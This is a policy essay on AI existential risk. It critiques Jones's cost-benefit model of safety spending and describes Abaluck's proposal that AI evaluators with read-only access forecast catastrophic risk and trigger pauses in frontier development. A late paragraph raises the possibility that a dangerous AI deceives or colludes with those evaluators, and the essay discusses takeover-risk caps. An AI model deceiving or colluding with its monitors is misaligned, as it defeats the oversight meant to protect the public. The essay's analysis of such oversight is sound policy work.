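A government can decide whether a rule is worth its cost without a precise estimate. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers put on one life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19 to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

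In the main version of Jones's model, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending on safety removes part of that risk, with diminishing returns. If unlimited spending could halve the risk, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If unlimited spending could remove only 20 percent of the risk, the best choice is 5.9 percent of GDP, which lowers it to 0.93 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. Gilson (2026) reports that the best choice averaged a little over 8 percent of GDP, but was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or spending did not work.

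These shares look too high given the dollar value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person at today's income, but it would reduce risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000. In the case with the 20 percent limit, people would pay about $51,000 for a benefit of $7,000. The model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit.

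Using the price directly avoids this problem. A rule that was certain to halve a 1 percent ten-year risk would be worth $50,000 per person, or 5.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. A 20 percent cut would be worth 2.3 percent of GDP a year. A rule that costs 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade is worth having if it lowers the ten-year risk of everyone dying by about 0.09 percentage points. Even the smallest reduction in the earlier table, 0.13 points, would justify that cost, provided that side effects did not cancel it.

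The method gives unusable results when the risk is large. At the same price, halving a 10 percent risk would be worth 58 percent of GDP a year, which no country could pay. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that multiplying a made-up probability by billions of lives can justify almost any policy. The calculation is most useful for rejecting weak objections to cheap rules and gives much less support to very expensive rules. It leaves out future generations and catastrophes in which people lose control but survive.

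### Rules that follow the forecasts

Another option is to let a rule's strictness depend on future evidence. Gan points out that every rule for pacing AI fixes one thing and leaves another uncertain. A rule that fixes shares of compute determines when new capabilities arrive, but the risk then depends on how well safety research goes, while a rule that caps risk makes the length of the delay unpredictable.

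*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a rule of the second kind, with AI systems as the forecasters. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI evaluators with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. Frontier development would pause if the estimated risk exceeded a set threshold, and resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

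Each forecast must be worded as exactly as a betting contract. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Most current proposals would require action when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Abaluck wants a forecast to trigger the pause earlier, because a test may reveal the ability only after the dangerous step has been taken.

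Abaluck answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism by testing the evaluators on events that happen often, such as model releases, benchmark results and minor security incidents. In his analysis, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and less well than superforecasters, so he would add human forecasts until the models catch up. Accurate forecasts of these events would be evidence that the evaluators use inside information well, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast takeovers, which resemble none of these events.

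False alarms could also be common. If evaluators wrongly reported that the threshold had been crossed in 5 percent of monthly checks, a company would have an 84 percent chance of at least one needless pause within three years. Requiring two bad months in a row would cut that to about 8 percent if the errors were independent. They probably would not be, since the same evaluators would be reading much the same files each month. The requirement would also give a real danger an extra month to grow.

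Companies might hide information, and a dangerous AI might deceive the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck would use models from several developers, keep their identities secret from the companies and punish concealment severely, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code. These forecasts can give a government reason to act, but he accepts that they estimate the risk if development continues, without showing which rule would lower it most.

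There is still no agreed level of risk at which a government should act. Abaluck says only that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. The AI Futures Project gives an example cap of 1 percent a month on the risk of AI takeover from each company, which would allow three companies a combined risk of about 30 percent a year. Takeover need not mean extinction, but the two proposals could easily lead a government to opposite decisions about the same forecast.
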